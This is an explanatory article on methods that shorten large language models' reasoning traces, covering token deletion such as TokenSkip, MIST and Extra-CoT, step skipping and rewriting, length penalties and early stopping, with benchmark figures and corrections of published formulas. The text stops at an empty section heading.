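# Token-skipping and other efficient-reasoning methods for large language models: how they work and how they are compared

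## Reasoning tokens and the parts that all shortening methods share

Efficient-reasoning methods shorten the text that a large language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its answer. That text can run to many thousands of words. The user pays and waits for all of it, though much of it often doesn't improve the answer. Some methods delete single words from the reasoning, some drop or rewrite whole steps, some train the model to be brief or simply ask it to be, and some cut the reasoning off early. Interest in them grew quickly after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed that models solve many more hard mathematics and programming problems when they write out long reasoning.

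### Tokens, traces and training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is roughly four characters of English, and 100 tokens are about 75 words.

The model generates its output one token at a time. At each step, it passes the text so far through all its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text before the next step begins. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that generating n tokens therefore takes n sequential steps. Extra hardware can't run these steps in parallel, because each step needs the token that the previous one produced.

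A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the trace serves as working memory as well as a record. Users first obtained traces by asking for step-by-step work in the prompt. Developers train reasoning models to write them without being asked. OpenAI hides its commercial models' raw traces from users but still counts them as output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives their length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

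Two kinds of training affect the length of a model's traces: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a working model examples, each with a question, a trace and an answer. They adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it becomes more likely to produce those tokens. A model fine-tuned on short traces tends to write short traces. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, the score, or reward, can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, grew longer during this sort of training while its benchmark scores rose. Developers came to read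 growing length as a sign that training was working, which is part of why shortening methods are now needed.

### What a longer trace costs

OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 200-token question costs a fifth of a cent and a 20,000-token reasoning trace costs a dollar, even if the visible answer is one line.

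Delay has a slightly more complicated cause. At every step the hardware must read two things from memory: the model's weights, and a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far, which engineers call the key-value cache. The weights stay the same size throughout. The cache grows by one entry per token. In long reasoning this movement of data takes more time than the arithmetic does, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, add up the reads over a whole response. For a short question and an output of L tokens, running alone, they get

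T = cL + dL²

where T is the generation time, c covers reading the weights plus a fixed overhead per step, and d covers reading the cache. The squared term appears because the cache holds 1 entry, then 2, then 3, up to L, and those numbers sum to about L²/2.

In practice the squared term stays small even for fairly long outputs. On vLLM, a widely used serving program, Feng and colleagues found that a 128,000-token output took 1.24 times as long as a straight line fitted to short outputs would predict. A trace of a few thousand or even 20,000 tokens is much shorter than that, so halving it roughly halves the wait. Shortening methods reduce the number of tokens, while other ways to save, such as using a smaller model or storing its weights at lower precision, reduce the resources needed for each token.

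### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, or that makes the answer worse. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B is asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it requires 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model reaches the answer, 3, in its first 138 tokens. It then writes "Wait, let me confirm that" and goes over the problem again, using 122 tokens to check whether "half that much" might refer to something else and 54 to check whether a different unit might be involved. After rechecking the wording for a trick or a misreading, it finally answers 3. The whole response takes 1,248 tokens, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without the reasoning training, uses 30.

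That kind of overthinking only wastes money. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call it verbose and distinguish it from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. To tell the two apart, they split each trace at its line breaks, forced the model to answer after every piece, and noted the first point at which the forced answer was right. They classed everything after that point as verbose if the model's own final answer was also right, and as harmful if it was wrong.

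There is some evidence against lucky guessing as the main explanation for those early right answers. Guesses are more likely to be right on multiple-choice questions, so luck should produce a higher harmful rate there. Yet across models that reason about images, the rate was 0.11 for multiple-choice questions and 0.24 for open-ended ones. This comparison is not conclusive, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. The distinction between verbose and harmful overthinking matters when shortening traces, because the early-stopping rules that Caldarella and colleagues tried cut the verbose kind by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind.

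### Four choices

Every shortening method has to settle four things.

A shortening method needs a unit to remove, which can be a token, a step (a sentence or short passage containing one stage of the argument), or the rest of the reasoning trace after some point.

A shortening method needs a signal for choosing which text to remove. A separate model can score each token for importance, or a stronger model can judge which steps are essential. The signal can also be cruder, such as the total length of the response.

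Every shortening method acts at some stage of a model's training or use. Developers can shorten the reasoning traces in the training data, change the reward in reinforcement learning, change the prompt, or intervene during decoding, when the model generates its output token by token.

A shortening method also needs a coefficient, the number that sets how strongly it shortens the reasoning. This might be a target ratio, a penalty weight, a limit on words or tokens, or a threshold for stopping.

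The main families settle these as follows.

| Family | Unit removed | Signal | Stage | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token deletion | Single tokens | Importance score from a separate model | Training data | Target ratio |
| Step rewriting | Whole steps, dropped or condensed | A stronger model's judgement, or a score for each step | Training data | Number of steps allowed, or share of steps cut |
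| Length penalties | None fixed; the model learns what to leave out | Length of the response, usually together with its correctness | Reward | Penalty weight, or token cap during training |
| Short-reasoning prompts | None fixed; the model follows an instruction | The instruction itself | Prompt | Word or token limit in the prompt |
| Early stopping | Remainder of the trace | Confidence, entropy, trial answers, or a token count | Decoding | Stopping threshold, or token cap |

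For token deletion, *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the lowest-scoring tokens from a model's own correct traces and fine-tunes the model on what is left. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Ma and Wang, 2025) describes two methods that work on larger pieces of a trace. C3oT has GPT-4 rewrite long traces into shorter ones that keep the essential details, while SPIRIT decides which steps matter using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Both methods use the shortened traces as training data.

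A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the reward of longer outputs. One formula in the collection that Sui and colleagues assembled pays

1 − α·f(L)

for a correct answer of L tokens and nothing for a wrong one. Here f grows with length and α is the coefficient. At α = 0 brevity earns nothing, and as α rises a long correct answer loses more of its reward. ThinkPrune, another method of this family, uses a token cap in place of a weight: a correct answer earns its reward only if it arrives within the cap, and the developers tighten the cap as training proceeds.

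Prompting methods need no training. The simplest is the instruction "Be concise." Chain of Draft uses an instruction to write at most five words per step. TALE-EP first estimates how many tokens a question needs, then includes that number in the prompt.

Early-stopping methods monitor the trace as it grows. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals they use, including the model's confidence, the entropy of its predictions (how widely they spread over possible next tokens) and trial answers drawn from the partial trace. When the signal crosses a threshold, the program can insert the marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model then answers from the reasoning it has so far. Without that marker, a token cap on the whole output can cut off the reasoning partway, so the user pays but gets no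 answer. OpenAI warns of this and suggests that newcomers to its reasoning models leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

The rows don't show how each method's short trace relates to the full one. Early stopping keeps the beginning of the trace the model would have written anyway. A length penalty or a prompt makes the model write a different trace from the start, so there are no removed steps to inspect. Token deletion and step rewriting fall between these two cases. Their training data are shortened versions of real traces, but the fine-tuned model then writes new traces in the same shortened style.

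### The bet that part of a trace can go

All five families assume that part of the trace can be removed without changing the answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. They collected 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). They divided each trace into N steps, forced an answer after each step, and recorded the first step k at which the forced answer was right. The redundancy of the trace is 1 − k/N, the share of steps after step k, which the model could have done without.

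The average was between 61% and 93%, depending on the model and the problem set. In one 86-step DeepSeek-R1 trace about the domain of log x², the first step was enough. The other 85 either derived the same conclusion in other ways or considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. Other measurements also show that much of the reasoning is unnecessary. Guan and colleagues found that 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the point of highest accuracy.

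These figures probably overstate how much a method could cut from a trace. Zhai and colleagues began at step 1, so they could not tell whether the first step solved the problem or the model could have answered with no trace. Caldarella and colleagues did test the empty trace and often found it sufficient. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answered from the same openings, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. Finding k also requires knowing the right answer, which a shortening method doesn't have for a new question.

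Stopping a reasoning trace too early can sharply reduce accuracy. Zhai and colleagues tested a rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number. It cut the words by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate result before it does the final calculation. Some traces can't be stopped early at all without losing the answer. In a 45-step conversion between number bases, the answer could not be recovered until the last step.

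Removing steps from the middle of a chain of reasoning carries different risks from cutting off its end. When the same researchers deleted one step at a time, fewer than 9% of the steps were necessary in each of their eight test conditions. This result doesn't show that most steps can be deleted together. If two steps state the same intermediate value, either can be deleted alone, but deleting both may lose the answer.

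*How Much Thinking is Enough?* attributes the excess length of reasoning traces to the usual reward, which depends on correctness and ignores length. It models a trace as a series of moves, each of which attempts progress (succeeding with probability p), idles, or stops. A correct answer requires K successes. The paper's theorem that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal under a correctness-only reward is too strong as stated. The proof treats the number of attempts as independent of their outcomes, but a policy that can tell when it has K successes can stop then, after K/p attempts on average, and always be correct.

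A language model earns the same reward whether it stops when it has finished or idles for another thousand tokens. The reward therefore does not discourage length, and a language model that cannot tell whether it has finished does better to continue. Progress is also never lost in this theoretical model, so harmful overthinking cannot occur in it.

### Why each method is a curve

Two numbers describe how much a method has shortened:

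- Retained ratio: tokens after shortening divided by tokens before.
- Reduction rate: one minus the retained ratio.

A trace shortened from 1,000 tokens to 600 has a retained ratio of 0.6 and a reduction rate of 40%. Many papers call the retained ratio the compression ratio.

A method's accuracy and mean token count both depend on its coefficient, so neither is a fixed property of the method. Each value of the coefficient gives one accuracy and one mean token count, together called an operating point, and the operating points form the method's accuracy-token curve. For example, Xia and colleagues report that one 8-billion-parameter model using TokenSkip scored 86.1% on GSM8K with 198 tokens per trace at a target ratio of 0.9, and 78.2% with 113 tokens at 0.5.

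OpenAI offers its customers a coefficient of this sort, a reasoning-effort setting that ranges, depending on the model, from "none" to "xhigh". OpenAI describes "medium" as a "well-balanced point on the pareto curve of latency, performance and cost". Users would sensibly choose different settings for a simple classification job and for reviewing code for security holes.

If a method removes harmful overthinking, a light setting can raise accuracy while saving tokens, and only stronger settings start to remove steps that the answer depends on. The setting at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the model and the problems. On MATH-500, Zhai and colleagues found that the redundant share of a trace shrank as problems got harder for all four of their models. For the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 73% on the easiest level to 46% on the hardest, so a setting that doesn't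 lower accuracy on easy questions may remove needed reasoning on hard ones.

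## Deleting unimportant tokens and fine-tuning on what remains

Later token-deletion methods build on TokenSkip. It deletes tokens only from the training data, so no separate program has to edit the model's output at inference time.

### How TokenSkip works

Xia and colleagues start from the model whose traces they want to shorten and proceed as follows:

1. The model writes a trace for every question in a training set (7,473 questions for GSM8K, 7,500 for MATH).
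2. A program discards the traces that end in a wrong answer.
3. A small separate model, LLMLingua-2, gives each token in the remaining traces an importance score.
4. For each trace, the program draws a target ratio γ at random from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. It keeps the highest-scoring share γ of the tokens.
5. The program assembles a training example from the question, the number γ, the shortened trace and the answer, in that order. It never shortens the answer.
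6. The researchers fine-tune the model on all these examples together.

The user adds a value of γ after the question, and the fine-tuned model writes a trace that is roughly that fraction of the full length. The same weights handle all six values, so γ can change from one question to the next. The training examples with γ = 1 contain uncut traces, which help the model keep its ability to reason at full length.

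Fine-tuning minimises the usual loss for language models,

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, γ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the question and the yᵢ are the tokens of the shortened trace and the answer. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which training would make the desired tokens less likely.) Xia and colleagues left the model's original weights fixed and trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights that for a 14-billion-parameter model came to 0.2% of the total. Training took about two hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and two and a half for the larger one, on two consumer graphics cards.

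### Scoring the tokens

The results depend heavily on step 3. Selective Context, an earlier method for shortening prompts, measures the importance of a token by how surprising it is:

I₁(xᵢ) = −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that a language model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 scores 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.6. The rationale for deleting a predictable word is that a reader can fill it in.

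Scoring tokens by how surprising they are works badly for calculations. A capable model is almost certain that 42 comes after "2 x 21 =", so the result gets a low score although the answer depends on it. LLMLingua-2 had already objected that tokens near the end of a sentence tend to score low because of their position, and that a model that reads from left to right can't take later text into account. Microsoft's *LLMLingua* page adds that surprise may not be the right measure for trimming text.

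LLMLingua-2 treats the problem as classification instead. GPT-4 labelled the tokens in a collection of texts as important or not, and a small model that reads in both directions learned to predict the labels. Its score is the predicted probability of the label "important":

I₂(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ is important | x₁, …, xₙ)

where n is the length of the whole text. Xia and colleagues point out a weakness of their own choice, which is that LLMLingua-2 had no specific training on mathematics.

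Xia and colleagues compared ways of scoring token importance on GSM8K and found that LLMLingua-2 gave a better trade-off between accuracy and token count than Selective Context. Having GPT-4o delete the tokens itself worked better still, but it was too expensive to run over a large training set. In the preprint, they also let GPT-4o decide how much to cut from each trace. This balanced accuracy and length better than the fixed ratios did, evidently because the best γ differs from trace to trace.

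### An error in the printed threshold

The published formula for step 4 sets a threshold at the γ-quantile of the scores and keeps every token at or above it. A share γ of the scores lies below that threshold, so γ = 0.9 would keep only the top 10% of tokens instead of the intended 90%. The preprint by Xia and colleagues has a different error. It writes the threshold as a call to a percentile function in NumPy, a Python library, which takes a number between 0 and 100. Given 0.9, the function would return the 0.9th percentile, and the program would keep about 99% of the tokens.

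In TokenSkip's experiments, γ was almost certainly the share of tokens kept. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model wrote 93% as many tokens as before at γ = 0.9 and 53% as many at γ = 0.5. The documentation in a modified copy of Microsoft's LLMLingua code also defines the compression rate as compressed size divided by raw size. The threshold should therefore be the (1 − γ)-quantile, and anyone who rebuilds TokenSkip from the formula alone will delete the wrong share of tokens.

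### A worked example

In one GSM8K problem, Marcus is half Leo's age and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. The task is to find Leo's age. The table shows the model's trace before and after deletion.

| Full trace | After deletion |
|---|---|
| Let's break it down step by step | break down |
| Deanna is 26 years old | Deanna 26 |
| Marcus is five years younger than Deanna | Marcus five younger |
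| so Marcus is 26-5=21 years old | 26 - 5 21 |
| Marcus is half of Leo's age | Marcus half Leo's age |
| so Leo's age is twice Marcus's age | twice Marcus |
| Since Marcus is 21, Leo's age is 2x21=42 | Marcus 21, Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42 |

The deletion cuts the text from about 46 words to about 20 and keeps every number and every step of the argument. However, it removes the equals sign from the first calculation but not the last, and it leaves "twice Marcus" without a subject.

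Xia and colleagues gave the shortened trace to Llama-3.1-8B and asked it to restore the full original. The model produced a fluent solution, and they conclude that shortened traces stay interpretable. I₂ may well keep enough of the trace to keep it interpretable, but the test is weak because the prompt also contained the question, so the model could have solved it afresh. The "restored" text also included equations, such as M = D − 5, that were not in the original.

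### Results on short traces

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The realised ratio is the retained ratio of the traces the fine-tuned model wrote.

| Target ratio γ | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Realised ratio | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Realised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.2% | 213 | – | 48.6% | 503 | – |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 214 | 1.00 | 48.2% | 505 | 1.00 |
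| 0.9 | 86.1% | 198 | 0.93 | 47.8% | 448 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 84.3% | 170 | 0.80 | 47.3% | 399 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 82.5% | 150 | 0.70 | 46.7% | 349 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 81.1% | 129 | 0.61 | 42.0% | 318 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 113 | 0.53 | 40.2% | 292 | 0.58 |

Accuracy falls with every cut on both benchmarks. On GSM8K the loss is fairly steady. On MATH-500 it is small down to γ = 0.7 and then jumps by almost five points, though some of the loss there comes from a token cap that shrank along with γ. The time per GSM8K question fell from 5.96 to 3.40 seconds at γ = 0.5, nearly in proportion to the number of tokens.

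Larger models lost less accuracy. At γ = 0.5 on GSM8K, accuracy dropped by 9.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, 5.4 for the 7-billion version and 1.7 for the 14-billion version. TokenSkip's best-known figure comes from the 14-billion model at γ = 0.6, where the average trace went from 313 tokens to 181 and accuracy from 93.1% to 92.7%, a difference of about five questions out of 1,319. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding shortcuts between the important tokens. Grade-school problems may also be so easy for the 14-billion model that it needs little of its trace, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

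On GSM8K, fine-tuning added little over simply asking for a shorter answer. The instruction "Be concise." brought the unmodified Llama model down to 161 tokens at 82.9% accuracy. Interpolating linearly between TokenSkip's results at γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.8 gives about 83.5% at that length, so fine-tuning added roughly half a percentage point. TokenSkip's advantage is that it can shorten outputs further and control their length better. On MATH-500, the short instructions saved only 3% to 6% of the tokens. Asking the model to cut half its words saved 11% on GSM8K and 6% on MATH-500.

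Cutting the output off at a fixed length meets the length target, but at half length, accuracy was 7.0% on GSM8K and 27.4% on MATH-500. This baseline is easy to beat because a response that stops midway usually contains no answer. An early-stopping method that makes the model answer from its partial trace would be harder to beat.

Control over length has a lower limit. When Xia and colleagues added target ratios of 0.3 and 0.4 to the training mixture, the actual ratios at these settings were far from the targets, and control got worse over the whole range. They attribute this to the loss of critical information in such heavily cut traces, which prevents the model from learning a consistent way of writing from them.

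TokenSkip held up well on other subjects. After training on MATH alone, the Llama model scored 58.1% on science and engineering questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, using 189 tokens at γ = 0.5. The unmodified model scored 58.5% with 356 tokens. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on similar questions went from 272 tokens to 128, while its accuracy went from 80.3% to 80.6%. But both tests are multiple-choice, and Xia and colleagues didn't run the models without a trace, so the traces may have contributed little in the first place.

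### Shorter steps, not fewer steps

The fine-tuned models write about as many steps as before, with fewer words in each. In a problem about the cost of pastries, the trace shrinks from 180 tokens to 115, and both versions have the same four steps. In another, on simplifying √242, the trace shrinks from 252 tokens to 142, while the number of steps rises from seven to eight.

Xia and colleagues also compared full traces by the 14-billion-parameter model with its traces at γ = 0.7. The tokens that appeared only in the full traces mostly had low LLMLingua-2 scores. So the model did learn to omit low-scoring tokens on new questions, but that doesn't show that the scores correctly identify which tokens matter.

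This limits how much token deletion can reduce overthinking. When a reasoning model reaches the answer and then checks it four more times, deletion should make each check shorter but keep all four. Xia and colleagues lacked the computing power to test TokenSkip on long-reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview, so how well it works on such traces was still an open question in 2025. In their main tests, traces averaged at most about 500 tokens.

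### Reading importance from the model itself

LLMLingua-2's scores reflect GPT-4's judgement of which words matter in a text, but the model that produces the answer may rely on different ones. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a method that replaces the outside scorer with measurements inside that model.

For each token, a language model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Engineers call this the residual stream. Let hᵢ be the numbers for token i, x the question, c the trace and a the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues define two scores. Necessity is the drop in the log-probability of the answer when they set hᵢ to zero:

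φᵢ = log P(a | x, c) − log P(a | x, c with hᵢ = 0)

Sufficiency starts from the model with the question and no trace. It is the gain in the log-probability of the answer when they insert hᵢ, taken from the full run, at the last position:

ψᵢ = log P(a | x, hᵢ inserted) − log P(a | x)

The two scores pick out different tokens. Across 100 MATH traces, the correlation between their rankings was −0.07. In one GSM8K trace, necessity was high for the intermediate numbers and the final answer, while sufficiency was high for words about buying and spending. Numbers and operators rank higher under the combined score than under the other scores Zhao and colleagues examined.

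Computing either score exactly takes a separate run of the model for every token, so Zhao and colleagues use a first-order approximation. For necessity, they calculate how fast the answer's log-probability changes with each number in hᵢ (the gradient) and multiply this by hᵢ. The result estimates the effect of setting all the numbers to zero. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token, and a second does the same for sufficiency. Among the top-scoring half of the tokens, the approximation agreed with the exact calculation on 81% for necessity and 76% for sufficiency, compared with 50% expected by chance. To get the final score, they put both scores on a common scale and add 0.6 of necessity to 0.4 of sufficiency.

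Zhao and colleagues then deleted tokens and fine-tuned with TokenSkip's recipe, using the same original traces for every scorer so that only the scores differed. The table gives averages over target ratios from 0.5 to 0.9, relative to a model they fine-tuned on uncut traces.

| Model and benchmark | MIST: accuracy change | MIST: tokens saved | TokenSkip: accuracy change | TokenSkip: tokens saved |
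|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | −2.4 | 21.3% | −4.3 | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −1.3 | 13.4% | −2.1 | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | +5.3 | 9.3% | −4.1 | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | +1.2 | 10.6% | −2.3 | 13.8% |

The paper describes the accuracy changes as percentage points in its text but as relative changes in its table, so their exact size is uncertain, though their direction is consistent. On GSM8K, MIST kept more accuracy and saved more tokens. On MATH-500 it saved slightly fewer tokens, so part of its advantage there may come from cutting less. Scoring tokens by surprise worked very badly, in line with the objections to Selective Context. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by 29.2 points while saving 17.6% of tokens.

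The savings are also much smaller than the targets. The target ratios averaged 0.7, equivalent to a 30% saving, but no method in the table saved more than 21.3%. Zhao and colleagues explain that γ determines how much text they delete from the training data but doesn't limit what the model writes later. They also requested each ratio with a sentence asking for a percentage cut in words, whereas TokenSkip uses the bare number. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, Xia and colleagues' own figures average a 28% saving, compared with 13.8% here. The shrinking cap probably accounts for some of that gap.

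MIST needs the model's weights and the correct answers, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it. Zhao and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and none of them were long-reasoning models.

### Cutting traces to a quarter of their length

*Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) aims for target ratios as low as 0.2, lower than TokenSkip could control. Its method, Extra-CoT, has three stages: a better scorer, fine-tuning at several ratios, and reinforcement learning.

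In mathematics, LLMLingua-2 breaks formulas apart and scores a trace without using the question. The scorer from Tang and colleagues addresses both faults. In about 30,000 mathematical traces, they turned each formula into a single unit that the scorer must keep or drop whole. They gave GPT-4o the question and a numbered list of the units, and it returned only the numbers of those worth keeping. They then trained a small model to make the same choices, with the question included in its input.

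For the second stage, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on traces at ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. A special token in the prompt specifies one of these ratios. Another lets the model choose the ratio, which it outputs before reasoning. The table compares the results with Tang and colleagues' own implementation of TokenSkip on the same model. Token counts include only the thinking section.

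| Method and target ratio | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.8% | 873 | 64.2% | 1,675 |
| TokenSkip, 1.0 | 83.7% | 916 | 54.4% | 1,696 |
| TokenSkip, 0.6 | 78.5% | 770 | 47.4% | 1,517 |
| TokenSkip, 0.2 | 59.1% | 273 | 23.4% | 660 |
| Extra-CoT, 1.0 | 86.7% | 902 | 64.0% | 1,698 |
| Extra-CoT, 0.6 | 85.5% | 641 | 59.6% | 1,304 |
| Extra-CoT, 0.2 | 80.2% | 303 | 47.8% | 481 |
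| Extra-CoT, ratio chosen by the model | 86.3% | 569 | 63.0% | 1,312 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 210 | 64.8% | 452 |

TokenSkip performs far worse here than in its original tests. On MATH-500 it lost almost ten points even at a ratio of 1.0, where it skips nothing. It uses the same weights for every ratio, so training on badly damaged short traces may also have harmed the full-length ones. It also failed to control length, since targets of 0.8 and 0.6 both produced about 1,520 tokens. Tang and colleagues think the model learned to ignore the requested ratio because the low-ratio examples were of poor quality.

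On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the original TokenSkip tests, Extra-CoT scored 89.4% and TokenSkip 86.0% at a target of 0.5, but Extra-CoT used 189 tokens and TokenSkip 151. When they used nearly the same number of tokens (222 for Extra-CoT and 217 for TokenSkip), both scored 89.9%. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, Extra-CoT was more accurate and used fewer tokens, scoring 77.0% with 132 tokens against TokenSkip's 73.9% with 141. The better scorer seems to help most when the model is small or a large share of the tokens is deleted.

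Longer traces proved harder to shorten. On MATH-500, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the unmodified Pangu-Embedded-7B averaged 5,511 tokens and scored 77.2%. Setting the target to 0.8 of the original length reduced the average to 4,748 tokens and raised accuracy to 79.4%. A target of 0.2 reduced the average only to 2,822 tokens, about half the original length, and accuracy fell to 66.0%.

The third stage trains the model to choose low ratios when it can still answer correctly with them. Tang and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on each training question at all five ratios. They set the question's reference ratio to the smallest one at which the model was right both at that ratio and at every larger one. They discarded questions with erratic results, such as a right answer at 0.2 and a wrong one at 0.6, because these suggest a lucky guess. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer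 received a bonus if the model had chosen a ratio below the reference and a deduction if it had chosen one above. A wrong answer was penalized more heavily below the reference than above it, which steers the model towards longer reasoning on hard questions. A further term rewarded traces whose length matched the announced ratio.

The model chooses the ratio in its first output token, hundreds of tokens before the answer shows whether the choice was good. Tang and colleagues therefore gave that token its own reward. Without this reward, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 64.8% to 59.6%, and the traces got longer.

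Reinforcement learning made the largest difference of the three stages. At a target of 0.2, Extra-CoT scored 47.8% on MATH-500 with 481 tokens before this stage and 64.8% with 452 tokens after it. The final model answered three more questions correctly than the unmodified model and used 73% fewer tokens. The average time per question fell from 1.82 to 0.77 seconds. TokenSkip at its lowest ratio took 1.94 seconds, longer than the unmodified model, even though its token count had dropped by more than half. The token counts exclude responses that the evaluation program couldn't parse, so long failed responses may explain the extra time.

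Deletion gave the model a starting point, but it could then learn other ways of being brief during reinforcement learning, because the rewards don't require the final traces to be clipped versions of longer ones. The gains didn't fully carry over to other subjects. On the science and engineering questions from MMLU, the final model used 330 tokens instead of 1,081, but its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 67.1%.

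## Deleting or rewriting whole reasoning steps

Methods that work on whole steps can remove the repeated checks that token deletion only shortens. Some drop the steps with the lowest scores. Others have a language model write a shorter version of the trace, which may merge or reword steps.

Deleting whole steps leaves the remaining sentences grammatical, but it also removes any numbers in the deleted steps, whereas token deletion can remove the words around a number and keep the number.

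### When a step can go

A step is redundant if everything that later steps need from it also appears in the question or in another step. In the problem about Leo's age, the line "Leo's age is twice Marcus's age" is redundant because it only rewords the question. The line 26 − 5 = 21 is not redundant, because the final calculation doubles 21 and nothing earlier gives Marcus's age. Without that line, the model has to do both calculations at once.

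In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) inserted five kinds of redundant step into GSM8K solutions: exact repeats, paraphrases, needless subdivisions of a calculation, circular arguments, and true but irrelevant facts. Models built to grade reasoning steps mostly kept these additions, and one with 72 billion parameters kept 84% of the exact repeats. Such graders check for errors, and repeating a correct step does not introduce one.

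Lee and Yu's own score combines four measurements: a step's similarity to the previous step, its similarity to the question, how much information it carries for its length, and how much it changes the meaning of the text so far. Their program deletes steps that repeat the previous one or stray from the question. If a step is relevant but wordy, or makes little progress, a language model merges it into its neighbour.

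To test the edited traces, Lee and Yu removed the final answer and had Llama-3.1-8B work it out from the remaining text. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.1% with 31% fewer tokens, compared with 82.0% for the full traces. Deleting a random half of the steps saved about as many tokens (33%) but lowered accuracy to 66.7%. Deleting the low-progress steps instead of merging them lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which they attribute to losing steps that connect other parts of the argument. The procedure saves no tokens on the original question, since the model has already written the full trace, but it could produce shorter training data.

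### Training a model to skip steps

Whether a step is needed also depends on how large a jump the model can make. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained models to make larger ones:

1. They fine-tuned a model on complete solutions, adding the instruction "Solve it in n steps" to each question, where n was the true number of steps.
2. They asked the model to solve the training questions again in one or two fewer steps.
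3. They kept the solutions that were correct and had the requested number of steps.
4. They added these to the complete solutions, fine-tuned on the mixture, and repeated the process from step 2, for five rounds in all.
5. They fine-tuned a final model on the mixture without the instruction, so that it would decide for itself when to skip.

One task was algebra in unfamiliar symbols. Isolating x in A·B·x·C − D/F = 0 takes four steps if the model moves one term at a time. A two-step solution moves D/F and then divides by A, B and C together. At first, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) got 8% of its answers right when it had to skip one step and 3% when it had to skip two. By the end of training, over 90% of its shortened solutions were correct.

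The other tasks were adding long numbers and following a list of turns to find the final direction. The model at first ignored requests for fewer steps on these tasks, so Liu and colleagues used rules to make some shortened examples. For directions, they removed adjacent turns that cancel, such as right followed by left. These turns are redundant because together they leave the direction unchanged. For addition, they merged two single-digit additions into one two-digit addition. This work isn't redundant, so the model still has to do it, but within a single step.

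On problems like those in training, Llama 2's solutions shortened from 3.19 steps to 2.43 in algebra and from 2.86 to 1.46 in addition, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Accuracy rose on some longer problems, from 85.9% to 90.7% on moderately longer algebra problems and from 0.1% to 14.0% on additions where one number had four to seven digits. Training for longer on complete solutions alone didn't produce these gains.

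Keeping complete solutions in the training data still helped. When Liu and colleagues trained phi-3-mini, another small model, it scored 99.0% on the moderately longer algebra problems with the mixture and 93.7% with shortened solutions only. All three tasks are artificial, and results on the longest problems varied a lot between training runs. The main results count steps rather than tokens, so they don't show how much generation time the models saved.

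### Rewriting by a stronger model

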